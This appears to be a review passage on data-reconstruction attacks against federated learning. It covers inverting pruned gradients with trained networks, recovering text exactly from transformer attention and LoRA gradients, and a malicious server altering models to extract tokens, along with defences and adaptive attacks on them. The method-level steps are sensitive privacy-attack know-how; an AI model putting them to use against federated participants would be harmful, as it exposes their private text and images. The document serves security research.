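The attack in *Learning To Invert* trains a network to recover data from gradients instead of searching for the data. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker has auxiliary data, which he feeds through the shared model to compute gradients. He applies the victim's defence to these gradients and trains a second network to recover the auxiliary data from the result. If the defence is pruning, he prunes the gradients he trains on. The network then learns from examples how to recover data from pruned gradients, so nobody has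 to design a suitable measure of distance.

Gradients depend on the model's current parameters, so the attacker probably has to train a new network to attack a round much later than the last one he attacked. Training a network took about an hour and a half on one graphics card for images and three hours for text.

In the image tests, the auxiliary data were the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the victims' images came from the test set. The table shows the mean squared error for single images, with complete gradients and with 99 percent of the entries pruned. The second attack, by Jeon and colleagues, searches only among images that a generative model can produce, and it also uses auxiliary data.

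| Attack | LeNet, complete | LeNet, pruned | ResNet20, complete | ResNet20, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 0.022 | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.171 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.062 | 0.238 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.023 |

Wu and colleagues adapted the two older attacks to pruning by comparing only the non-zero gradient entries, but the attacks still did not work well. This suggests that knowing about the defence helps little if the rest of the attack is weak.

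#### Compared with a blind guess

An error of 0.029 is easier to judge against that of an attacker who ignores the gradient and guesses the average colour for every pixel. CIFAR-10 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so this attacker would have a mean squared error of about 0.25², or 0.06.

By this measure, the attack of Geiping and colleagues did worse than a blind guess on both pruned networks. On ResNet20, it did worse even with complete gradients, so its failure there is not evidence about pruning. The attack of Jeon and colleagues did no better than a blind guess on ResNet20 with complete gradients. Only LeNet therefore allows a fair test of how pruning affected the older attacks, and there the attack of Jeon and colleagues still beat a blind guess with 99 percent of the gradient entries pruned.

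With pruned gradients, Wu and colleagues' network had about 50 percent less error than a blind guess on LeNet and about 60 percent less on ResNet20. Without pruning, it had over 90 percent less on LeNet and 70 percent less on ResNet20. Pruning therefore protected much of the detail on LeNet but little on ResNet20, where the attack was less accurate even without pruning.

Results were more modest on other measures. On LeNet, pruning reduced the SSIM of Wu and colleagues' reconstructions from 0.85 to 0.38. Their LPIPS with pruning was 0.472, almost the same as the 0.474 for Jeon and colleagues' attack. So in this case the new attack recovered pixel values more closely, but its images did not look much more like the originals.

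#### What 150 numbers can contain

LeNet has about 15,000 parameters, so pruning 99 percent of its gradient leaves about 150 numbers for an image with 3,072 values. At 32 bits each, those numbers can hold at most 4,800 bits, and their positions in the gradient can add about 1,200 more. The image takes 24,576 bits, about four times that total.

But 150 numbers are enough for a rough picture. A grid of 7 by 7 coloured squares takes 147, and it would show an image's main colours and where it is light or dark. The surviving entries of a gradient probably describe an image less efficiently. Even so, the count makes it plausible that an attacker could recover the layout of an image from them but not its fine detail.

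The attacker needs the auxiliary data to interpret these numbers. His network learns from it which kinds of image usually produce a certain pattern of surviving entries, and how neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. It then fills in what the gradient doesn't determine with the most likely values. Because Wu and colleagues trained the network to minimise squared error, it tends to return a blurry average of all the images that fit, whereas BigGAN returns one sharp image that may be wrong in its details.

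Comparing the reconstruction error with that of the average image also separates what came from the victim from what the attacker already knew. If the pruned gradient contained no information, the network could do no better than return the average image every time, with an error of about 0.06. The drop to 0.029 must therefore come from the victim's gradient, although the attacker needed auxiliary data to interpret it.

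The attacker does not need much auxiliary data. With only 5,000 auxiliary images, the attack was nearly as good as with 50,000, and with 500 it still beat both older attacks against every defence. But the data must resemble the victim's. When the victim's images came from five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and the auxiliary images from the other five, the error was very high. Adding artificial images with realistic frequency patterns reduced the error to 0.045 on pruned gradients, slightly worse than the 0.043 of Jeon and colleagues' attack, which had more suitable auxiliary data.

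How many gradient entries a participant still sends after pruning depends on the size of the model as well as the percentage pruned. Pruning 99 percent of the gradient leaves about 2,700 numbers for ResNet20, almost as many as a CIFAR-10 image has values. ResNet-18, which Huang and colleagues used, has about 11 million parameters, so a participant who prunes 99.9 percent still sends about 11,000 numbers, more than three for each value in the image.

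Sending only the sign of each gradient entry protected LeNet less than pruning did, with a reconstruction error of 0.014. This is consistent with how much information each method can retain, since 15,000 signs can hold 15,000 bits, while the pruned gradient holds at most 6,000.

Wu and colleagues tested batches of only one or four images. With batches of four, the error on pruned gradients was 0.031 for LeNet and 0.038 for ResNet20, both lower than the error of a blind guess. They expect larger batches to require better networks.

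### Sentences from one percent of the gradient

A sentence contains far less information than a photograph, so pruning has to remove much more of the gradient to hide it. Wu and colleagues attacked BERT as it learned to classify sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, and a small transformer as it learned to predict the next token in Wikipedia passages from WikiText. Both models kept their embedding layers fixed. The table gives the share of tokens each attack put in the right place. TAG is a gradient matching attack for text.

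| Attack | CoLA, complete | CoLA, 99% pruned | WikiText, complete | WikiText, 99% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAG | 8.4% | 5.7% | 74.1% | 34.3% |
| Trained on real text | 61.9% | 58.9% | 89.6% | 70.8% |
| Trained on random words | 52.0% | 38.7% | 91.1% | 86.2% |

On CoLA, pruning 99 percent of the gradient reduced the trained network's performance by only three percentage points. The victim still sent 860,000 gradient values for a single short sentence.

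The gap between TAG and the trained network is smaller than these figures suggest, because TAG found many of the right words but put them in the wrong places. On a measure that ignores word order, TAG's overlap with the original CoLA sentences was 51 percent with complete gradients and 43 percent with pruned ones, compared with 65 and 60 percent for the trained network. The older attack could therefore already reveal much of what a sentence was about.

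From the pruned gradient for the victim's sentence "the weights made the rope stretch over the pulley", the trained network returned "the weights kept the rope stretched broke the pulley". It recovered all but the first word of a long sentence about a senator, but its version of a third sentence, about Bill smoking and Susan hating him, was near nonsense. Where its prediction was uncertain, the network often filled in a frequent word such as "the". A reader could easily mistake some of these filled-in words for the victim's own.

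The last row of the table helps to measure this filling in. Wu and colleagues trained the network on random sequences of words that matched real text only in word frequency, so it could not learn grammar or which words go together. It still put 86 percent of the tokens from WikiText in the right place after pruning, so nearly all of these must have come from the gradient. It even did better than the network trained on real text. On CoLA, it scored 20 points lower than the network trained on real sentences, which suggests that knowledge of typical sentences contributed a good part of that network's 59 percent.

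Wu and colleagues suggest that the results are better on WikiText because a model that predicts the next token has the text itself as its labels, and labels are easy to recover from a gradient. Their text experiments used one passage at a time, so they do not show how well the attack separates the sentences in a batch.

### One entry in a thousand

*Using Highly Compressed Gradients in Federated Learning for Data Reconstruction Attacks* (2022) reports successful reconstructions at an even higher pruning rate, with only 0.1 percent of the gradient left. Huang and colleagues had considered this level of pruning necessary for protection. The attack compresses the dummy gradient in the same way as the victim's. To make up for the lost information, it starts from a generated image instead of the random noise used in earlier attacks. After a first search, a purpose-built network removes noise from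 the result, and the search continues from there.

The paper calls this a 700-fold improvement because it says earlier attacks needed 70 percent of the gradient. The figure compares how much of the gradient the attacks need, not the quality of the images. It also understates what earlier attacks could do, since Huang and colleagues had recognised images reconstructed from gradients with 90 percent of the entries pruned.

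When an attack starts from a generated image, it is harder to tell how much of the result came from the victim. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* tested this with complete gradients, starting its attacks from the victim's own image with varying amounts of noise added. For two of the five networks, both Swin transformers, the attack reconstructed the image from any starting point. For the other three, it recovered recognisable content only if the starting image resembled the victim's, so a good result on those networks is weak evidence of what the gradient leaks. Evaluations of attacks on pruned gradients should therefore report how good the starting image was.

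Attacks on compressed gradients can also be fast. *Fast Generation-Based Gradient Leakage Attacks against Highly Compressed Gradients* describes an attack that uses a generator trained in advance to turn the features from a network's convolutional layers into images. The attack obtains the features of a whole batch from the compressed gradient and passes them to the generator, which takes a few milliseconds. An attacker could therefore process the updates of many participants in every round, which would be impractical at 15 minutes per batch.

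### Evidence in favour of pruning

Liu and colleagues compared several defences and found that pruning gave the most protection for a given drop in the model's performance. They judged each defence by the best result that any of four attacks achieved against it. One of the attacks was their own, which first recovers features from the gradient and then looks for images with those features. They attacked a ResNet-18 with images from CIFAR-10. The table shows the lowest root mean squared error among the four attacks for batches of four images, and the model's final training loss.

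| Defence | Lowest reconstruction error | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of entries removed at random | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 90% of entries removed at random | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Smallest 50% pruned | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Smallest 90% pruned | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Smallest 99% pruned | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Strongest noise tested | 0.22 | 1.76 |

Pruning 90 percent of the gradient entries protected the images better than the strongest noise did and harmed the model much less. With 99 percent pruned, the reconstructions were almost unrecognisable.

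Pruning also did far better than removing 90 percent of the entries at random, even though it keeps the largest entries, which make up most of the gradient's length. A likely reason is that random removal leaves the gradient pointing in the right direction on average, so an ordinary matching attack can still find the image. Pruning distorts the gradient systematically, as in the small example above, and pulls the search towards the wrong image. If so, an attacker who corrects for this distortion would remove part of pruning's advantage.

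If pixel values run from 0 to 1, blindly guessing the average colour gives a root mean squared error of about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. All four attacks did worse than that when 90 or 99 percent of the gradient was pruned. This casts further doubt on the result, because the best of these attacks does not show how much an attacker could learn.

None of the four attacks trains a network on pruned gradients. Wu and colleagues' errors for batches of four, with 99 percent of the gradients pruned, correspond to about 0.18 for LeNet and 0.19 for ResNet20, well below 0.27. LeNet and ResNet20 are much smaller than ResNet-18, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues say they could not try every attack and ask others to add more to the comparison. A network trained to invert the pruned gradients of the same ResNet-18 would be an obvious one to add.

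## Language models: gradients of single layers and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning adapts a large language model that has already learned from general text to a narrower task. Participants usually freeze most of the parameters to save memory and bandwidth, and some methods train less than 1 percent of them. Frozen parameters have no gradient to send, whereas a participant who prunes a gradient computes all of it and then withholds most of the entries. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) notes that earlier observations suggested training so few parameters might also make inversion harder.

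### What freezing the embedding layer removes

Participants often freeze the embedding layer. This blocks attacks such as FILM, which reads the batch's words from that layer's gradient and then searches for a plausible order for them. If participants also freeze the table of position embeddings, which records each token's position, the attacker loses direct evidence of word order too.

But the attacker still has the embedding table, because it is part of the model. The attacker therefore knows the vector that each token feeds into the next layer, and that layer's gradient is a mixture of those vectors. Freezing the table also keeps each token's vector the same in every training step, which makes it easier to recognise.

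In *FedSpy-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) froze both tables and attacked BERT while it trained on hospital notes. With four notes in a batch, they recovered about two thirds of the words on average. They recovered nearly all of one note about a newborn's admission to intensive care, including most of the baby's name.

### Testing every token in the vocabulary

Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, showed that an honest-but-curious server can often recover text exactly from the gradients of two attention layers. Attention layers let each position in a text draw on other positions. Each one multiplies its input by three weight matrices, known as the query, key and value matrices. The input Z has one row for every token in the batch and d columns, where d is the width of the model (768 for GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMa-2 7B). The gradient of the query matrix is

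∂L/∂W = Zᵀ (∂L/∂Q),

where Q is the result of multiplying Z by the query matrix W. This is error times input again, so the gradient's rank is at most the number of tokens in the batch, and each of its columns is a combination of the tokens' embeddings.

Suppose that d is 3 and the batch has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). The columns of the gradient might then be (2, 1, 5), (1, −1, 1) and (1, 2, 4). In each column, the third number equals twice the first plus the second. Any combination of the two embeddings has this property, so the columns and both embeddings lie in the same plane. The attacker can test whether each token's embedding in the vocabulary lies in this plane. The embedding (1, 0, 2) passes, while (3, 1, 4) fails because its third number would have to be 7.

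An attacker recovering text only has to test a finite list of candidates, whereas images have to be unmixed because a pixel can take almost any value. The test works if the batch has fewer tokens than the model has dimensions and the tokens' errors are linearly independent. Petrov and colleagues prove that the gradient's columns then span exactly the same space as the true embeddings, and that a random vector has zero probability of lying in that space.

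The attack on a model such as GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it, has four steps:

1. Compute the space spanned by the columns of the query gradient, for each of the first two attention layers.
2. For every token at every position, measure how far its embedding lies from the first layer's space. Keep the tokens whose distance is below a small threshold, which allows for rounding errors.
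3. Run each possible first token through the first block of the model and test the result against the second layer's space.
4. Extend each surviving beginning with every candidate for the next position, test again, and repeat until no sequence can grow.

The second layer is necessary because the first reveals only which tokens occurred at each position, not which of them belong to the same sentence. By the second layer, each position's values also depend on the tokens before it, so a candidate beginning that mixes tokens from two sentences fails the test.

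With 32 sentences of 12 tokens and 32 candidates at each position, there are more than a billion billion possible sequences, but building them one token at a time and extending only the beginnings that pass takes about 12,000 tests. In an experiment with 32 sentences and GPT-2, the first layer narrowed the candidates for the opening token from about 50,000 to under 300, and the second layer left only the correct 32.

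BERT is harder to attack because each position depends on the whole sentence, including later words. The attacker therefore has to test complete sentences rather than only their beginnings. Petrov and colleagues reduce the work by recovering short sentences first and removing their tokens from the candidates, and they try at most 10 million sequences.

### Recovery rates and the limit on tokens

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure the overlap between the words in the reconstruction and the original. A score of 100 is perfect. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, so it also reflects word order. The SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes collections contain text from film reviews.

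| Model and data | 16 texts | 32 texts | 64 texts | 128 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30.3 |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 13.7 |
| GPT-2, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 98.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| LLaMa-2 7B, CoLA | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| LLaMa-2 7B, SST-2 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| LLaMa-2 7B, Rotten Tomatoes | 100 | 100 | 97.9 | 99.7 |

ROUGE-2 scores were almost as high as ROUGE-1 scores wherever the attack worked, so it also recovered word order. The attack on BERT was nearly perfect with one or two texts. With eight, ROUGE-1 ranged from 37 on Rotten Tomatoes to 74 on SST-2.

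The attack collapses on GPT-2 because the batch has too many tokens. A batch of 64 reviews with 20 tokens each has 1,280 tokens, far more than the model's 768 dimensions. The columns of the gradient can then span the whole space, so every token in the vocabulary passes the test. LLaMa-2 is more than five times as wide, so the attack can recover correspondingly larger batches. The number of sentences matters only because it affects the number of tokens, and the attack perfectly recovered a single legal text of 512 tokens from GPT-2.

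Federated averaging does not necessarily prevent the attack. Petrov and colleagues had a participant train GPT-2 on 16 reviews for ten passes in batches of four, which makes 40 local steps, and still recovered the text with a ROUGE-1 of 95. The first layer's inputs stay the same in every step, so the sum of the steps is still a combination of the same embeddings. The second layer's inputs shift as the model learns, and with a learning rate five times as high the score fell to 84. These results make local steps less reassuring than Du and colleagues suggested, but only for participants with little text. All the text that a participant uses before sending an update counts towards the limit, and a thousand reviews would contain more tokens than the width of either model. With secure aggregation, the tokens of all participants count towards the limit.

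### A single matrix

The attack uses only the gradients of two query matrices, which make up about 1 percent of GPT-2's parameters and half a percent of LLaMa-2 7B's. It would work just as well without the rest of the gradient. A random 1 percent of the entries would not be as useful, because the test needs whole columns.

Li, Xu and Dras (2024), in *Seeing the Forest through the Trees: Data Leakage from Partial Transformer Gradients*, found that text could leak from the gradients of a single transformer layer, including layers in the middle of the model, and even from those of one linear component with 0.54 percent of the parameters. In BERT, one query, key or value matrix is this size, with 590,000 of the model's 110 million parameters. A participant who freezes all but one layer may therefore still reveal text, whichever layer it is.

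They also reported that applying differential privacy to the gradients gave only limited protection. Meerza and colleagues found a similar result with full fine-tuning of BERT on batches of four film reviews. They limited the size of the gradient and added random noise, going no higher because stronger settings substantially reduced accuracy. This lowered their attack's ROUGE-1 score from 77 to 59. Noise this weak provides little formal privacy, so neither result shows that stronger noise would fail.

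Participants could instead freeze the attention layers, since these leak so much. *AEGIS* (2026) proposes this defence and reports that it does not meaningfully reduce fine-tuning quality, because attention patterns learned from general text carry over to new tasks. Freezing these layers removes the gradients used in the 2024 attack. But the gradients of other linear layers also combine those layers' inputs, so participants who keep training them may need to protect those gradients too.

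### What a low-rank adapter sends

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is one of the most widely used ways to fine-tune a model cheaply. It keeps a weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + AB.

A is a d × r matrix and B is an r × d matrix, where r is the rank of the adapter. The participant trains only A and B. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, they have about 131,000 entries together, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

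Let G be the gradient that the participant would have computed for the whole matrix W. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂A = G Bᵀ  and  ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ G.

A participant who uses LoRA therefore sends two projections of the full gradient, and the attacker knows both projection matrices because they are part of the model. The gradient of A has only r columns, but in the first attention layer each column is still a combination of the tokens' embeddings. The span test still applies, but the batch must now have fewer tokens than r.

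The test fails when there are too many tokens, as the small example shows. With r = 1, the attacker might see only the column (2, 1, 5). Neither (1, 0, 2) nor (0, 1, 1) is a multiple of it, so the test rejects both true tokens. The column still depends on them, but the attacker would have to test pairs. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the number of combinations rises steeply with the length of the text.

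Training usually starts with B set to zero, which makes the gradient of A zero as well. Petrov and colleagues therefore trained LLaMa-3.1 8B for three epochs before attacking it. With r = 256 and a batch of four film reviews, they achieved ROUGE scores of about 95. They call a rank of 256 standard for LLaMa-2, whereas Sami and colleagues give the typical range as 1 to 64. Four reviews of 25 tokens each total 100 tokens, which is below 256 but above 64, and a single long sentence can exceed a rank of 16. At the lower ranks, LoRA protects most batches against the exact form of this attack.

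### Partial recovery from smaller gradients

An attacker who can't identify tokens exactly may still recover many of them. Meerza and colleagues return to gradient matching but penalise artificial embeddings for straying from the space spanned by the gradient's columns. For fine-tuning with few parameters, they add a second penalty that keeps the embeddings small in the directions the gradient leaves undetermined, which are most of them. If the model has 4,096 dimensions and the adapter has rank 16, there are 4,080 such directions. The second penalty makes the search more stable but can't restore the information the projection removed.

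The attack then orders the tokens. It tries each candidate token in the first position, computes the gradient and keeps the token whose gradient is closest in direction to the participant's. It then does the same for the next position. For LLaMa-2 trained without adapters, ordering the tokens this way raised ROUGE-2 on batches of four CoLA sentences from 23.5 to 93.1, while ROUGE-1 stayed at 96.6 because the words did not change.

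The table gives ROUGE-1 on CoLA with four sentences per batch, for this attack and for the one by Petrov and colleagues. SLoRA is a version of LoRA for federated learning. FedAdapter instead inserts small trainable networks between the frozen layers.

| Model | Attack | Full fine-tuning | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Petrov and colleagues | 90.3 | 61.2 | 39.1 |
| BERT | Meerza and colleagues | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
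| GPT-2 | Petrov and colleagues | 100 | 58.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-2 | Meerza and colleagues | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | Petrov and colleagues | 100 | 48.7 | 38.1 |
| LLaMa-2 7B | Meerza and colleagues | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

Sharing the smaller gradient reduced leakage. On LLaMa-2 with FedAdapter, the better attack recovered about 41 percent of the words instead of nearly all, and its ROUGE-2 fell from 93 to 30. Some of the remaining score probably comes from common words like "the". Even so, 41 percent of a medical note or a private message could include a name or a diagnosis, and participants cannot choose which words stay hidden.

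With full fine-tuning, wider models leaked more text in large batches, but here LLaMa-2 leaked the least under both methods, possibly because an adapter leaves more directions undetermined in a wider model. Meerza and colleagues used batches of four sentences because earlier attacks recovered nothing meaningful from larger batches under these methods.

*Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also found that larger batches reduced leakage. It tested ReCIT, an attack that tries to recover personal details such as names by combining tokens extracted from the gradient with what the model has memorised. The share of personal details recovered fell as the batch grew from 2 to 16 and then to 128, whether training used LoRA, FedAdapter or full fine-tuning. A participant who uses LoRA with one or two texts per batch therefore gives up much of the protection a larger batch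 could add.

### Adapters that leak more

Some adapters are easier to attack than LoRA. A bottleneck adapter is a small network that compresses its input to fewer numbers, applies an activation function and expands the result. Some designs place one directly after the frozen embedding layer. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) attacks this arrangement, assuming an honest-but-curious server.

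The first layer of such an adapter is fully connected and has biases. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a combination of the embeddings of all the tokens that activated the neuron. The attacker does this for every neuron and tests which tokens in the vocabulary have embeddings in the span of the results, which gives an unordered list of the tokens in the batch. The attacker then builds sentences from the list, discards those that are ungrammatical or make no sense, and tests the rest against the gradient of a second adapter deeper in the model.

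With batches of up to eight texts, the attack scored between 99 and 100 against BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B. Against Qwen, it still scored 100 with 128 texts from each of the three collections. It did equally well against GPT2-Large on CoLA, but on both film-review collections its score dropped from 100 with 32 texts to zero with 64.

The narrower bottleneck in GPT2-Large's adapter may explain why it is harder to attack than Qwen. Chen and colleagues prove that the attack can identify at most as many tokens as the bottleneck has neurons. In their main experiments, the bottleneck was half as wide as the model, giving 640 neurons for GPT2-Large and 1,792 for Qwen. A batch of 64 reviews can easily contain more than 640 different tokens. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that GPT2-Large is harder to attack because each position draws only on earlier words, but Qwen has the same property,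 so this can't explain the difference.

A bottleneck of half the model's width is wide for a method meant to save parameters. When Chen and colleagues narrowed it to a quarter and an eighth, the attack recovered less, as the theorem predicts. They also used only the first two transformer layers of each model. The near-perfect scores therefore show how much wide adapters in early layers can reveal. A narrow adapter deeper in the network would probably reveal less.

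Their comparison with older attacks is hard to interpret. Many of the scores they list for those attacks are identical to the ones Petrov and colleagues measured on complete gradients, so these scores do not show how the attacks perform on adapters.

Pruning the adapter's gradient reduced leakage further. The attack scored 60 to 65 with 90 percent of the entries pruned, about 25 with 99 percent and below 5 with 99.9 percent. The span test relies on accurate gradients, so an attack designed for pruned gradients, like the trained network of Wu and colleagues, might recover more. Adding noise did not affect the attack when the noise was weak enough to leave the model intact, and stopping the attack took enough noise to make the model unusable. The server added this noise after combining the participants' gradients, so it could not protect them from the server itself.

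### A server that changes the model

The limit on tokens that protects LoRA at low ranks applies when the server does not modify the model. Sami and colleagues consider a malicious server that supplies both the pretrained model and the adapters and can prepare them for the attack.

The attack changes the position embeddings so that each position has values around 100 in its own dimensions, while ordinary word embeddings lie between −1 and 1. It also sets the attention layers to pass tokens on almost unchanged. In the gradient of the LoRA matrix B, each of the r vectors is then a weighted sum of all the tokens in which one chosen position far outweighs the others, so the server can read that position's token directly. One layer reveals up to r tokens, and each further layer can target different positions. With a rank of 8, the attack could reveal 88 tokens by using 11 of the 12 layers in a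 BERT model.

Sami and colleagues recovered text and images with high fidelity, without auxiliary data. The altered model may train badly, which could alert participants to the server's tampering. Sami and colleagues argue that many participants would not notice, because they download pretrained models without checking them and train in the background, for example while a phone charges overnight.

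Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, found that two things limit the quality of reconstructions from vision transformers with LoRA. The gradients carry less information, and frozen position embeddings don't indicate where each image patch belongs. In their attack, the server prescribes trainable position embeddings inside the model's blocks, and the gradients of these embeddings provide the missing position information. They conclude that LoRA alone does not prevent leakage. But the attack requires participants to agree to train and share parameters that standard LoRA leaves frozen.

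## Newer partial defences and the dispute over realistic conditions

Gradient pruning withholds small entries because the model can do without them, not because they reveal the most. Several newer defences instead choose what to withhold or alter to hinder the attacker, and their designers report strong protection with almost no loss of accuracy. Other researchers defend partial measures by arguing that reconstruction attacks succeed only under conditions that real systems rarely meet.

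### Protecting a single layer

Sun, Li and colleagues proposed a defence called Soteria in 2021. They argued that attackers learn most from a fully connected layer near the end of an image classifier, whose gradient reveals the features that earlier layers computed from the image. The participant looks for a few features whose removal would make the attacker's reconstruction differ as much as possible from the original image. The participant then zeroes the matching entries in that layer's gradient and leaves the other layers' gradients unchanged.

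*Revisiting Gradient Pruning* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested Soteria with a ResNet-18 and images from CIFAR-10. Against the attack of Geiping and colleagues, Soteria reduced the SSIM of the reconstructions from 0.95 to 0.37, while the model's accuracy fell only from 93.6 to 92.9 percent.

But the attacker can leave the layer that Soteria protects out of the comparison. Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout*, and the reconstructions were about as good as without any defence. *SVDefense* instead tested an attack that sets the same entries to zero in the dummy gradient as Soteria does in the real one. The reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images then had an SSIM of 0.85 with Soteria and 0.84 without it.

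The unprotected layers are enough because they also contain information about the image. Du and colleagues attacked GoogleNet, an image classifier built from blocks of parallel convolutions, using the gradient of a single block with 2.27 percent of the parameters. The reconstructions were closer to the original images than when the attack used the whole gradient, with an LPIPS of 0.088 compared with 0.205. They explain that a small, informative part of the gradient is easier to match than all of it. If so, hiding the other layers may not weaken the attack.

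### Removing the largest entries as well

Xue and colleagues argue that ordinary pruning fails because it keeps the wrong entries. They derive what they call a non-rigorous bound on the attacker's error. The bound grows with the distance between the shared and true gradients, and ordinary pruning keeps that distance small because it removes only the smallest entries.

The largest entries also reveal the label. Suppose a classifier assigns three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the third class is correct. The errors at the outputs are then 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. The error for the correct class is always as large as all the others combined, so its row stands out in the last layer's gradient.

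Dual Gradient Pruning therefore removes both the largest and the smallest gradient entries. In the main experiments, the participant zeroed the largest 5 percent and the smallest 75 percent in each layer, and sent the remaining 20 percent. The participant adds the withheld values to the next round's gradient. Without this step, some models trained badly or not at all. The table compares this method with ordinary pruning that also keeps 20 percent, again for the attack of Geiping and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

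| Defence | SSIM of reconstructions | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 93.6% |
| Largest 20% kept | 0.77 | 93.4% |
| Dual Gradient Pruning | 0.29 | 93.4% |

Both kinds of pruning also worked against a malicious server that inserts an extra layer to capture the images, an attack that can otherwise copy many of them exactly. Pruning reduced the SSIM from 0.93 to about 0.05 or less, while Soteria had no effect. However, none of the attacks in this comparison was adapted to the pruning.

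The distance argument fails against an attacker who prunes the dummy gradient too, however many large entries are missing. Take again the fully connected layer with input (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and errors 0.5 and −1.0, and remove the largest of its eight gradient entries and the three smallest:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | −0.90 | −0.40 | 0 |

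The attacker gets the second input value from 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The error of neuron 2 must then be −0.90 / 0.9 = −1.0, which gives the third input value as 0.4. When the participant kept the four largest entries, the attacker could recover only the second value. Removing the largest entry did not hinder the attacker, because he could work it out from the others. The participant also sent a more informative entry in its place.

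*SVDefense* tested an attack that prunes the dummy gradient in the same way as the defence. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM was 0.84 without a defence, 0.76 with Dual Gradient Pruning and 0.69 with ordinary pruning of 90 percent, so the newer method no longer had an advantage over ordinary pruning.

### Sending a different direction

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CENSOR*, replace the gradient altogether. For each layer with gradient g, the participant draws a random vector r and subtracts the part of it that points along g:

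r − (⟨r, g⟩ / ⟨g, g⟩) g,

where ⟨r, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result is at right angles to g. The participant scales it to the length of g, produces 20 such candidates for the whole model and sends the one that lowers the loss most.

Zhang and colleagues attacked gradients from single images in the first round of training. The defence reduced the SSIM of ImageNet reconstructions from 0.45 to 0.01 against an attack that searches with a generative model. In a separate CIFAR-10 run with 100 participants, the model reached about 86 percent accuracy with or without the defence.

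These two results are hard to reconcile. If a participant moves the parameters by a small step η in direction G, the loss changes by about −η⟨g, G⟩. This is zero when G is at right angles to g, so any improvement must come from the curvature of the loss. Choosing the best of 20 random candidates adds at most log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, of information about the data. That limits what the update can reveal, but it also leaves the model little to learn from.

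The published algorithm may partly explain the good accuracy. It starts with the original gradient as its best candidate and replaces it only if a random candidate lowers the loss. If none of the 20 random candidates does, the participant sends the original gradient unprotected.

Zhang and colleagues recommend using the defence only for the first few epochs, since most of the attacks they tried failed after that. *SVDefense* kept it on throughout training, and accuracy on four tasks fell by between 8 and 18 percentage points. *SVDefense* also tested an attacker who waits until the participant switches the defence off, and this attacker reconstructed much better images.

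Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker imitates the defence many times and averages the results, but it did no better than the ordinary attack. That is unsurprising, because the average of many random vectors at right angles to a gradient tends towards zero.

### Keeping only the strongest components

*SVDefense* retested five earlier defences on MNIST. They included PRECODE, a layer with random values that Scheliga and colleagues place before a network's output. The table gives the reconstructions' PSNR, a logarithmic form of the mean squared error. A higher PSNR is better for the attacker, and an increase of ten points means a tenth of the error.

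| Defence | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| CENSOR, first five epochs | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| PRECODE | 3.6 | 57.4 |
| Smallest 90% pruned | 12.9 | 36.1 |
| Soteria | 10.8 | 38.7 |
| Dual Gradient Pruning | 9.7 | 35.6 |

The attacker made simple adaptations, either pruning the dummy gradient or treating PRECODE's random values as additional unknowns, much as the Dropout Inversion Attack treats dropout masks. The paper concludes that a defence should irreversibly change every entry of the gradient.

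Its own method uses the singular value decomposition, which splits a layer's gradient matrix into components of decreasing strength. The participant keeps the strongest until they make up a share T of the total squared strength. He sets this share with the formula

T = 1 − exp(−βe),

where e is the entropy of the components' squared strengths and β is 0.3 by default. The entropy is low when a few components dominate, which tends to happen when most of a participant's data belong to one class. Such data were easier to reconstruct, so the formula gives them more protection. With an entropy of 4 the participant keeps 70 percent of the squared strength, and with an entropy of 2 he keeps 45 percent.

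On CIFAR-10, this reduced the SSIM from 0.84 to 0.14. Accuracy was slightly higher than without a defence, for example 79.9 instead of 78.0 percent for recognising spoken keywords. Part of that gain comes from the server giving more weight to participants with balanced data, which it did not do for the undefended model.

The method also did well against a demanding adaptive attack. The attacker trained a network on auxiliary data to invert the truncated gradients, following Wu and colleagues. The reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.047 on CIFAR-10, only about a fifth below the 0.06 of a blind guess. The same kind of attack recovered much more from pruned gradients, though the settings may have differed. The paper calls such auxiliary data unrealistic and says an attacker who had them would have little reason to attack. But someone with a public collection of faces may still want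 to see a particular person's face.

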